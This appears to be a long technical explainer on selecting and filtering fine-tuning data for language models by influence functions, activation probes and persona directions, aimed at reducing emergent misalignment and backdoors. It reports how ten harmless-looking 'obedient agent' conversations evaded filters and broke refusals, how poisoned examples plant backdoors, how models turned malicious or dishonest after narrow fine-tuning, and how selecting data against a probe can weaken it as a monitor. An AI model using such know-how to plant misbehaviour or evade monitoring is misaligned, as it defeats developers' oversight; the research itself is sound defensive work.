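# Curating fine-tuning data with signals read from inside the model

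## Fine-tuning data and what can be read inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that developers set in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns language from an enormous amount of general text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a much smaller collection of examples to make it an assistant, a coding tool or a tutor. Developers therefore choose these examples carefully, usually by reading the text or having another program read it. A newer approach is to examine what happens inside the model when it processes an example and how training on that example would change it.

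### Two kinds of training example

In supervised fine-tuning, an example consists of a prompt and the response the model should learn to give. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual form as a system prompt with standing instructions, a user's message and a target response. Training adjusts the weights to make each target response more probable given what precedes it. It does this by minimising the loss, −log p(response | prompt), which is smaller for responses to which the model already assigns a higher probability. In an example from a medical dataset in *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a person with diabetes asks about the pros and cons of sometimes skipping insulin, and the response warns that this is never safe and refers them to their doctor.

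Preference training needs a second response to the same prompt. The medical dataset happens to contain one, which recommends skipping every third dose. Set side by side, the two answers would make a preference pair, with the warning as the chosen response and the bad advice as the rejected one. In the older procedure, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes, developers first train a separate reward model on such pairs and then use its scores to train the language model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO for short, that trains on the pairs directly. It compares the model with a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting point:

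loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(chosen) / p_ref(chosen) ) − log( p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected) ) ] )

Here σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and β is a constant that controls how closely training keeps the model to the reference. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, then with β at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so a pair with swapped labels pushes the model just as hard in the wrong direction.

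### Activations, directions and probes

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, typically thousands long, for every token and passes it to the next layer. This list is the activation at that layer and token. A 200-token example therefore produces 8,000 activations in a 40-layer model, so representing the example as one vector requires selecting or combining activations. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) uses the final-layer activation of the response's last token. Another common choice is to average the activations of all tokens at one middle layer.

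An activation made up of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and a concept such as harmfulness often varies along one direction in that space. Experiments provide causal evidence for some of these directions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) added a multiple of one direction to the activations of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and the model began giving malicious answers. Subtracting the direction from the activations of models that already gave malicious answers suppressed those answers. They found the direction with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many directions, called features, without using labels. Theirs had 2.1 million features, each of which should ideally stand for a single concept.

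When labels exist, a linear probe is simpler. This small classifier multiplies each number in the activation by a coefficient and adds up the results. Suppose activations had only two numbers. If two harmful texts had activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two harmless texts had (1, 2) and (1, 4), the means would be (4, 1) and (1, 3). Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives the direction (3, −2), so a text with activation (a, b) scores 3a − 2b. The midpoint between the means scores 3.5, which can serve as the threshold. The probe would then classify a new text at (4, 2) as harmful, since it scores 8, and one at (2, 3) as harmless, since it scores 0. Real probes have thousands of coefficients, which researchers usually fit by regression rather than by subtracting means.

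A probe detects whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the intended property. If the harmful texts were all longer than the harmless ones, for example, the probe might detect length instead of harm. When Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes for dishonesty in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, they kept only questions that the model had answered correctly when it was not pressured to lie, so that the probes would not detect ignorance instead of dishonesty.

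### The gradient of an example

An activation describes how the model processes a text, whereas a gradient describes how training on that text would change each of the model's weights. For every weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss on the text would rise if the weight increased. A training step moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers that loss, by an amount that the learning rate controls.

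He and colleagues show how to compare two examples on this basis. After one training step on example A, the loss on example B falls, to a first approximation, by the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. With only two weights, gradients of (2, −1) and (1, 1) and a learning rate of 0.1, the predicted fall is 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 0.1. If the product were negative, training on A would make B less likely. When B is a harmful answer, the product is a rough score for how far A pushes the model towards harm. Influence functions, the best-known way of tracing behaviour back to training data, refine the same idea. Gradients are large and slow to compute, though. A model with seven billion weights has a gradient of seven billion numbers for every example, and computing it takes a backward pass through the network, whereas activations need only a forward pass.

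### What the text does not show

A careful reader can catch a good deal of bad data without looking inside the model. When Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 score 100 explicitly harmful examples against a rubric, it gave every one the top harm score. OpenAI's moderation tool did much worse, flagging only 17 of the instructions and 21 of the answers. Harmful data is harder to filter when nothing in the text looks harmful.

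The same team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. After a single pass over Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly did somewhat less damage. Fine-tuning weakened the models' refusals, so they complied with more harmful requests, even though nobody had chosen the data for that purpose. Data chosen for that purpose can have a much larger effect. Fine-tuning on ten handwritten conversations, in which the model takes on the name of an absolutely obedient agent and carries out innocent requests, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of replies with the worst grade from 0% to 87.3%. Neither the filters nor GPT-4 flagged any of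 these conversations.

Those models date from 2023. Later studies have found other side effects of ordinary data, though the evidence varies in strength. *SoK* (2025), a study of security in AI coding tools, examined 17 variants of two models and found that fine-tuning on data without code led them to write programs that worked but were less secure. Kowal and colleagues trained a Qwen2 base model on a public collection of assistant conversations and saw its score for "evil" rise from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 100. That effect is small, and 2–3% of the collection was already toxic.

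Fine-tuning on bad examples from one narrow domain can cause broad misbehaviour, which Jan Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. They reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Unlike weakened refusals, this misbehaviour can appear when the user asks for nothing harmful. Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect with wrong advice on health, law, personal finance and other subjects. A model that had learned to give bad advice on car maintenance proposed robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The effect varies from one test question to the next, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) includes this variation in its definition. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) sets out the leading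 explanation, which is that the bad data amplifies directions for villainous characters that the model acquired in pre-training.

Someone reading the data would see its faults but could hardly guess their consequences. One dataset in Kowal and colleagues' experiments consists of school arithmetic, half of it wrong. In one item, a girl sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the answer doubles 48 instead of halving it, a mistake that doesn't suggest malice. The obviousness of an error also seems to be a poor guide to its effect, since subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice in Wang and colleagues' tests. Part of that difference may come from the grading, because models trained on the obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the graders set aside as incoherent.

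### Three acts and two roles

Once an example has a score, the developer can remove, reweight or relabel it. Removal is the simplest, but the model then loses whatever else the example taught. Reweighting keeps the example but multiplies its loss by a factor such as 0.2, so that it counts a fifth as much. Relabelling corrects the example, by replacing the response in supervised data or, in a preference pair, where this may be enough, by swapping chosen and rejected. The best score for choosing what to remove may not be the best for choosing what to reweight or relabel. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an image classifier small enough to compute the exact effects of removing examples and of giving them extra weight, and found that the two effects ranked the training examples differently.

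The same internal signal can also be used after training to monitor the finished model for misbehaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim have this use in mind, because a model with hidden aims may produce outputs that look fine. Wang and colleagues propose it as an early warning, because their "toxic persona" feature sometimes rose before their sampled test answers showed any misalignment. Using a signal to select data may conflict with using it to monitor the model. If a developer has chosen the data to keep a probe's reading low, a low reading may then be weaker evidence that the model is behaving well.

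Researchers were using activations to clean training data before today's language models existed. In 2018 two groups worked on defences against backdoors in classifiers. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding mislabelled examples with a mark, such as an odd pixel or a sticker, to the training set, so that the model learns to misclassify anything with that mark. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, trained a network on the poisoned images, found the direction along which the activations within each class varied most, removed the images furthest out along it and trained again. This almost eliminated the backdoor in most of their tests. The same procedure failed on raw pixels, because only the trained network had amplified the mark enough to separate the poisoned images. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural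 Networks by Activation Clustering*, split each class's activations into two clusters, which separated over 99% of the poisoned examples from the clean data in both images and film reviews. Subtler marks separate less well (*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, 2021), but the approach is still in use, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code. These filters looked for a small group of examples that the network handled differently from the rest of their class, regardless of whether the examples were harmful.

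### Two tests of a selection method

Researchers judge a selection method in two ways, which can give different results. The first takes less work but needs data in which the bad examples are already known. The method ranks all the examples, and the researcher computes the area under the ROC curve (AUC). *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) explains AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The second way is to edit the data as the ranking suggests, retrain the model and measure its behaviour. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, includes both, and its retraining test first removes the 30 examples that look most unsafe.

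Suppose three of six examples, A, B and C, are bad. A adds 10 points to the model's rate of harmful answers, B and C add 1 point each, the clean examples D, E and F add nothing, and the effects sum. The developer will remove the top-ranked example. The first method ranks them B, C, A, D, E, F. Every bad example ranks above every clean one, so its AUC is 1, but removing B takes away only 1 of the 12 points. The second method ranks them A, D, B, E, C, F. It orders only six of the nine bad–clean pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.67, but removing A takes away 10 points. A and B have the same label even though A has ten times the effect. Kowal and colleagues found similar variation within a label in their synthetic datasets, where some "misaligned" examples were more misaligned than others and produced models that scored higher for the bad trait.

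Li and colleagues report a reversal with a different cause. They mislabelled a fifth of 45,000 small photographs and ranked them all with two gradient-based methods, LiSSA and TracIn. LiSSA had the higher AUC, 0.759 against 0.716. But when they removed the top tenth of each ranking and retrained, accuracy rose by 1.4 points with LiSSA and by 3.2 with TracIn. AUC covers the whole ranking, but only the top tenth was removed, and 83% of the photographs in TracIn's top tenth were mislabelled, against 65% in LiSSA's.

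Retraining is the better test because a developer cares about the model rather than the ranking. But it requires a training run for every setting, covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to measure, and gives noisy results. In another experiment, Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B, a language model, and removed the 500 examples that each method ranked highest. One version of a method called LESS found about 11% of the poisoned examples, no better than a random draw. Yet the attack's average success rate fell to 62%, compared with 81% after random removal. The 62% is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 29 points, so most likely one run failed to learn the backdoor for reasons unrelated to which examples were removed.

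## Influence: scoring an example by its gradient

The dot product of two gradients predicts how a single training step on one example changes the loss on another. But fine-tuning takes many steps over many examples, and the rest of the data can reinforce or undo one example's effect. Influence functions account for this by estimating how the finished model would differ if one example had been given slightly more weight in training. Frank Hampel introduced them in statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

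### The definition

Suppose training has found the weights θ* that minimise the average loss over N examples. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

(1/N) × [ L(z₁, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ) ] + ε × L(z, θ)

where L(z, θ) is the loss on example z when the model has weights θ. The minimum shifts a little, and any measure f of the model's behaviour shifts with it. The influence of z on f is the rate at which f changes as ε rises from zero:

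influence = df/dε = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

∇L is the gradient of the example's loss, and ∇f is the gradient of the behaviour measure f, which lists how fast f changes with each weight. The raised T marks a dot product. H, the Hessian, is a square table of the second derivatives of the average training loss, which describe how steeply that loss rises as the weights move away from the minimum. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a push on the weights into the distance they move before the pull of the other examples balances it. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against the gradient.

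*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) derives the formula from the fact that the total gradient is also zero at the new minimum. The extra example adds ε∇L to the gradient, and a shift in the weights adds H times the shift. These cancel when the shift is −εH⁻¹∇L, and the dot product of this shift with ∇f gives the change in f. An example normally has weight 1/N, so removing it means setting ε to −1/N.

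The sign of an influence score depends on how influence is defined, and a developer who mixes up the conventions will delete examples from the wrong end of the ranking. If f is the loss on a harmful response, a negative influence means that the example makes the response more likely, so a developer would remove the most negative examples. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, take f to be the log-probability of a response, which reverses the rule. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, leave out the minus sign because they define influence by reducing an example's weight.

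### A case with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights. The loss on a harmful response, f, has gradient (1, 1), and H is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so the training data resists changes to the first weight four times as strongly as changes to the second. Example A has gradient (2, 0) and example B has gradient (0, 1).

The plain dot product with (1, 1) is 2 for A and 1 for B, so A looks twice as harmful. The correction for curvature divides the first entry of each gradient by 4 and the second by 1, giving (0.5, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. The influences are −0.5 for A and −1 for B, so B is the more harmful example. A has the larger gradient, but it acts on a weight that the other examples constrain more strongly. With 1,000 training examples, removing B would raise the loss on the harmful response by about 0.001, and removing A by half as much.

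### Making the calculation affordable

The derivation requires a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues note that neural networks usually violate this, since developers rarely train them to convergence and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to each diagonal entry of H. This changes what the formula estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains that the result for a neural network approximates a "proximal Bregman response", which describes how the trained model would change if an example were given extra weight and the model were kept close to its current state. It does not directly predict the result of retraining without the example. Damping can also change the ranking. In the two-weight case, A and B tie when λ is 2, and A comes first again when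 λ is larger.

Size is the other obstacle. For a model with seven billion weights, H has 49 quintillion entries. The best-known approximation, EK-FAC, simplifies it in stages:

- It drops the curvature that comes from the network's own non-linearity and keeps only the part that comes from the loss at the output.
- It treats each layer separately, assuming no correlation between the gradients of different layers, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes.
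- Within a layer, it assumes that the incoming activations are independent of the gradients at the layer's output. Two small tables can then replace one large one. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this reduces 256 trillion entries to 32 million.
- It then measures how large the gradients really are along the directions that the two small tables define. This corrects the scale of the curvature but leaves any error in the directions.

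An older version, K-FAC, omits the last stage. In Hong and colleagues' tests on small networks that classify handwritten digits, closer approximations of H consistently gave better influence scores, and most of K-FAC's error came from the scale that EK-FAC corrects. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended the calculation to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, up from 300 million in the largest earlier application.

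TracIn (2020) leaves out the Hessian. It takes the dot product of the two gradients at several saved checkpoints, multiplies each by that checkpoint's learning rate and adds up the results. This follows the actual training run and doesn't require the model to have reached a minimum of the loss, but it ignores how much a change in the weights would raise the loss on the other data. If the gradients in the two-weight case stayed the same throughout training, TracIn would rank A first.

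Random projection saves storage by multiplying each gradient by a matrix of random +1s and −1s to produce a much shorter list of numbers. Apart from a constant factor, dot products between the short lists approximate those between the full gradients, although the small errors can change the order of examples with similar scores.

In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) combined these shortcuts to pick training data for a skill, given a handful of examples of it. They first trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, on a random 5% of the data and saved four checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they computed the adapter's gradient for every candidate example, adjusted it for Adam, the optimiser most developers use, and projected it down to 8,192 numbers. They compared the result with the average gradient of the target examples and kept the 5% of candidates that matched best. Training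 on those often gave better results than training on the whole pool of about 270,000 examples.

LESS compares gradients by cosine similarity, which ignores their magnitude. With plain dot products, the method had selected too many short responses, which tend to have large gradients because a response's gradient is an average over its tokens. But cosine similarity also ignores real differences in how strongly examples would change the weights. In the two-weight case, it gives A and B the same score, 0.71.

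To measure how much accuracy the shortcuts lose, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, retrained GPT-2, a small language model, 400 times and compared the measured changes in its loss with the changes each method predicted.

| Method | How it estimates influence | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through the whole training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Does so approximately, in a few segments | 0.39 |
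| EK-FAC | Uses the final model and approximate curvature | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Uses the final model and compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC shows that the effect of removing data is predictable in principle, but the method requires differentiating through the training run, so developers can use it only on runs they control. Methods that need less compute lose most of this accuracy. They can still be useful for filtering, because a developer removes examples from one end of the ranking, where the differences in influence are largest.

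### Which bad advice does the damage

Emergent misalignment appears in answers to many unrelated questions, so no single harmful response can serve as the behaviour measure. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) built a measure from graded answers. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on three of Wang and colleagues' collections of wrong advice, about cars, careers and education, with 5,900 examples in each. The fine-tuned models then answered 44 test questions ten times each. Qwen 3 32B, another language model, graded every answer from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9 (totally aligned), and scores below 3 counted as misaligned.

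They computed ∇f by subtracting each question's average grade from the grade of each answer and weighting that answer's gradient by the difference. If four answers to a question scored 8, 8, 2 and 2, their weights would be 3, 3, −3 and −3. Features that all the answers share, such as being in English or giving advice, then largely cancel out, leaving a direction that separates aligned answers from misaligned ones. The researchers scored the training examples against this direction with EK-FAC and with cosine similarity, which takes less compute.

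They tested each ranking by removing part of the data and retraining 12 times, with four random initialisations and three orderings of the examples. For comparison, they also ranked the data with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful prompts and responses from the text alone. WildGuard labelled all the wrong advice unsafe, so they used its underlying probabilities to decide which examples were worse. These are the results for career advice:

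| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | almost unchanged |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Every example in the set is bad advice, yet removing the least influential fifth made the model considerably worse, probably because the milder examples had been diluting the others. Removing the most influential fifth helped by only five points and left a badly misaligned model, so the experiment supports the ranking more than it supports filtering as a remedy. The gap between the two filtered models hardly changed when the researchers repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant, so the smaller size of the filtered sets does not explain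 it. On all three datasets, EK-FAC separated the two ends of the ranking slightly better than cosine similarity did.

Misalignment mostly rose with predicted influence across the whole ranking when Paulo and colleagues trained a separate model on each tenth of it. The most influential tenth produced about 20 points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the least influential tenth produced about 20 points less. Part of this difference reflects how well the examples teach anything at all, since models trained on the least influential fifth also learned the narrow task less well. They gave bad career advice slightly under 80% of the time, instead of about 95%.

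The researchers used the same 44 questions for the behaviour gradient and the test, which could be a flaw. To check, they rebuilt the gradient from only 22 of the questions and got nearly the same results.

The most influential examples include a reply that tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses, post on social media at random and hope for the best. One of the least influential replies recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. When a language model rated the examples on several qualities, overconfidence and clear wrongness correlated moderately with influence. Selecting data by those ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence. The link between clear wrongness and influence is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than obviously wrong advice. Paulo and colleagues have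 no convincing explanation for what makes an example influential.

They also tried a set in which half the advice was good. WildGuard separated good advice from bad almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the 20% of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest left the model slightly less misaligned than removing WildGuard's top 20%. Removing only 20% of the data leaves a set that is still at least three-eighths bad advice, so it helps to know which bad examples do the most damage. A developer who could remove half the data would do better to use WildGuard to delete nearly all the bad advice.

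Influence depends on the model as well as the data. Rankings from two OLMo runs with different random seeds correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between OLMo and models from the Qwen and Llama families, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.6 for the car advice, and some were negative for careers and education. Scores from other models still helped to filter OLMo's data, but generally less than OLMo's own scores did. Xia and colleagues, however, reported that small models could select data for larger ones and for other families. Their task was to find examples of a skill in a varied pool, which probably requires less precision than ranking thousands of similar pieces of bad advice.

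### Choosing what to trace

The target examples that define the behaviour matter as much as the treatment of H. LESS gives all the examples of a subtask equal weight. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, give more weight to those that the model is already inclined to produce. Each of their targets is a question with two responses. For tracing harmful data, one response shows the bad behaviour and the other does not, and the question's weight is

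π = p(bad) / ( p(bad) + p(other) )

where p is the average probability per token, so that long responses are not at a disadvantage. The method subtracts the loss gradient of the other response from that of the bad one, multiplies the difference by π and averages over all the questions. If the model gives the bad response an average probability of 0.4 and the other 0.1, the weight is 0.8. If the probabilities are the other way round, it is 0.2, and the question counts a quarter as much.

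Lin and colleagues prove that, for a small step, this weighting does at least as well as equal weights at increasing −log(1 − π), their measure of preference for the target behaviour. This result depends largely on the choice of measure. With log π, the same calculation would have given the weight 1 − π, which favours the bad responses that the model is least likely to give. Only retraining can show which weighting selects more damaging data.

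They therefore mixed correct data with 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% of harmful data (insecure code, wrong mathematics or wrong medical answers). They removed the examples that each method ranked highest, retrained three models and measured dishonesty on the MASK honesty benchmark. PRISM had the lowest rate, or tied for it, in 16 of the 20 settings. Averaged over all 20, dishonesty was 57.2% without filtering, 56.9% after random removal, 57.2% with LESS, 57.0% when a language model judged directly whether each example was harmful, and 53.1% with PRISM. In another experiment, on Qwen-3-14B, leaving out the preference weights made the ranking of harmful examples worse in all eight settings.

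These figures come from single runs, and random removal alone moved some results by about five points in either direction. But PRISM's lead is consistent enough that chance is unlikely to explain all of it. "Repair", the paper's word for the task, is too strong for nine of the 20 settings. In those, the model trained on the unfiltered mixture was already less dishonest than before fine-tuning, so the mixture had done no measurable damage.

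### Do influence estimates work on language models?

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) concludes that they mostly do not. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples, then checked whether the example ranked as most influential on a harmful answer was harmful. A random pick would be right 8% of the time. Three gradient-based methods were right between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time, while comparing activations was right 97.7% of the time. The gradient methods did well only when harmful examples made up half the data.

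The paper offers three explanations. The first is that damping overwhelms the Hessian. When most of H is close to zero, as it tends to be with LoRA adapters, adding λ makes the estimated curvature nearly equal in every direction, and the ranking reverts to that of the plain dot product. The second is that gradients become unstable late in training. These two are problems with the estimates, and MAGIC's close agreement with retraining suggests that a more exact calculation can overcome them, at least on a small model.

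The third explanation, which the paper calls more fundamental, is that changes in the weights do not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning moved Llama's weights by the same distance, 0.13, on harmless and on harmful data, but the success rate of harmful requests changed by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless data and 90.71 with the harmful data. This argument fails because influence depends on the direction of a change as well as its size. In the two-weight case, a shift of (1, −1) does not change the loss on the harmful response, while an equally long shift of (−1, −1) lowers it by 2.

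Later tests confirm that gradient methods are poor detectors. *DATE-LM* hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and scored each ranking by its average precision, which would be about 0.01 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. WildGuard scored 0.83, and LESS, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 0.63. When the researchers added safe refusals of harmful requests to the ordinary data, LESS fell to 0.37 while WildGuard barely changed. The gradient methods were confusing refusals with the harmful answers they resemble in topic and style. The benchmark also did not reproduce LESS's original success at choosing instruction data, since the examples LESS selected were no better than random ones on three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

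Some of the apparent errors may be real influence, though. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence containing a grammatical construction from a training set and retrained, to confirm that the model had learned the construction from those sentences. They then checked whether influence scores found those sentences. Among the ten highest-ranked sentences, the share that contained the construction reached 86% for one construction but only 30% for reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself". Most of the rest were still relevant, like "the boy hurt his knee". K-FAC was the most consistent method and plain gradient similarity the weakest. For two of the four constructions, the scores worked well only when the researchers subtracted the influence on an incorrect version of the sentence. Paulo and colleagues' centred grades and PRISM's paired responses supply a similar contrast, which the tests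 in *DATE-LM* lacked.

Influence scores do better when tested by retraining than when tested by detection. Paulo and colleagues changed misalignment in the predicted direction at both ends of the ranking. Each figure came from 12 runs, so this result would be very unlikely if the scores were noise. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to trace a model's knowledge of hazardous biology to individual tokens. Removing the most influential 10% of tokens raised the loss on a test of that knowledge by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. Even in *DATE-LM*, removing the examples that LESS ranked highest made the retrained model safer.

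These successes concern narrow data or a well-defined body of knowledge, and broad habits are harder to remove. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* that removing the examples most implicated in an OLMo model's use of bold type, or its habit of presenting both sides of an issue, often had very little effect. They also mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations and removed half the data. Misalignment fell from 18.7% to 13.9% with random removal, to 12.2% with EK-FAC and to zero with a language model as judge. When enough data can be removed to cover all the bad examples, and those examples are recognizable from their text, a good language model judge works better than an influence score.

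Deleting examples may also be the wrong way to use the scores. Luo and colleagues selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning data by its influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Across four models, deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses so that they declined, or so that they answered where the model should have declined, shifted the behaviour strongly in the intended direction, and much more than rewriting random examples did. The formula does not predict this, since a new response has a new gradient, but the selected prompts were evidently ones where the choice of response mattered.

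The same contrast appeared with harmful requests. Rewriting the responses that had most supported refusal raised OLMo2-7B's safety score on harmful jailbreak prompts from 0.79 to 0.88, while rewriting random examples raised it only to 0.80. The rewritten data also made the model refuse more harmless requests, which lowered its score on XSTest, a test for such refusals, from 0.52 to 0.25.

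## Directions and probes: scoring an example by its activations

Computing an influence score requires a gradient for every example and test answers that represent the behaviour in question. A direction in activation space can replace the test answers, and a developer who accepts some loss of accuracy can also skip the gradients. If one direction tracks how malicious a text is, the developer can measure how far each example lies along it with a single forward pass per example.

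### Three scores

Let v be a direction of length 1, and let a(x, y) be the activation at some middle layer when the model reads prompt x followed by response y, usually averaged over the response's tokens. The cheapest score, which Kowal and colleagues call the vector filter, is the projection of that activation on the direction:

vector filter = v · a(x, y)

The projection difference subtracts the same quantity for y′, the response that the model itself gives to the prompt before fine-tuning:

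projection difference = v · [ a(x, y) − a(x, y′) ]

Kowal and colleagues take this second score from earlier work on "persona vectors", which are directions for character traits such as evil or sycophancy.

Suppose that each activation has two numbers and that the direction for malice is (0.6, 0.8). One training response has activation (3, 1), which projects to 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Another has activation (2, 2), which projects to 2.8, so the vector filter treats the two as about equally bad. But the model's own answers to the same prompts have activations (2, 1.5) and (0.5, 1), which project to 2.4 and 1.1. The training responses exceed these by 0.2 and 1.7, so only the second example would teach the model much. The first prompt might ask about a massacre, so that even a careful answer would lie far along the direction.

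Concept Influence, the third score, keeps the influence formula and changes only the behaviour measure f. Instead of the loss on a harmful answer, f is the projection on v of the model's activation on a test prompt and answer:

Concept Influence = −∇( v · a_test )ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

With this sign, a positive score means that extra weight on example z would strengthen the concept, so a developer would remove the examples with the highest scores. Kowal and colleagues leave the minus sign out of this formula, although their ordinary influence formula has one. The scores that take less compute have the right sign only if this formula includes it.

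The change of target matters because the loss on an answer depends on every word in it. In one example, a fine-tuned model advised a user who wanted revenge to buy a weapon, and also mentioned identity verification and speech laws. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to group the training examples by topic and asked which groups had influenced this answer. Ordinary influence functions identified legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence identified slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

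They timed the scores on 1,000 examples:

| Score | Work for each example | Seconds per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | One forward pass | 57 |
| Projection difference | Generating the model's own response, and a forward pass on each response | 142 |
| Concept Influence | A gradient, combined with the inverse Hessian | 1,170 |

At these rates, 100,000 examples would take about 1.6 hours, 4 hours and 33 hours. Ordinary influence functions took 1,161 seconds, so changing the target adds almost no time. The figures for both gradient methods exclude the time to compute the inverse Hessian. Concept Influence also needs a model already fine-tuned on the whole dataset, because Kowal and colleagues take the test answers from it. The two faster scores need only the starting model, so a developer can use them before training anything.

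### From Concept Influence to a dot product

Kowal and colleagues derive the faster scores from the slower one by a series of replacements. Each replacement saves computation by ignoring something, so we can predict where the faster scores will go wrong.

They begin by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, which treats the loss as equally steep in every direction. This is the simplification that ranked A above B in the earlier two-weight case, when B was the more harmful example. What remains is a dot product of two gradients, and the chain rule splits each of them in two:

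score = −vᵀ J_test J_trainᵀ g

Here g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation, instead of the weights. J, the Jacobian, is a table of how fast each number in the activation changes with each weight. Read from right to left, the formula starts with the change in the activation that would lower the loss on the training example, converts it into the change in the weights that would produce it, and converts that into the resulting change in the activation on the test prompt.

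Only weights at or below the chosen layer can affect the activation there. An example that made the later layers respond more readily to a concept, without changing how strongly the model represents it, would therefore score zero. The full version of Concept Influence would also give it zero when the approximation of H treats each layer separately, as EK-FAC does.

The next replacement sets the product J_test J_trainᵀ to the identity matrix as well, which leaves

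score = −v · g

The simplified score no longer depends on the test prompt. It assumes that training changes the activation on any other prompt just as it changes the activation on the training example. In a single linear layer, where the activation is a weight matrix times an input, the product of the Jacobians is the identity matrix times the dot product of the training and test inputs. Suppose two training examples push equally hard along v, but their inputs have dot products of 5 and 0 with the test input. The first affects the activation on the test prompt and the second does not, yet both get the same simplified score. The relation is more complicated in a deep network, but the score can fail in the same way. In emergent misalignment, the training texts and test prompts have little in common, so the simplified score leaves out much of what a developer would want to know.

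Computing g still takes a backward pass through the later layers. The third replacement avoids this by using the difference between two activations, a(x, y) − a(x, y′), in place of −g. The reasoning is that training pulls the activation away from what the model would have written and towards what the example contains. At the very end of the network, the push has a similar form, and is exactly the output vector of the correct token minus the average output vector of the tokens the model expected. At a middle layer, the difference in activations is only a plausible substitute. It also depends on a single sampled response, y′, so if the model would give the training answer half of the time, the score depends on whether the sample happened to be that answer.

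The result is the projection difference. The vector filter leaves out the model's own response, so it doesn't require generating text, but it cannot distinguish the two examples in the worked case.

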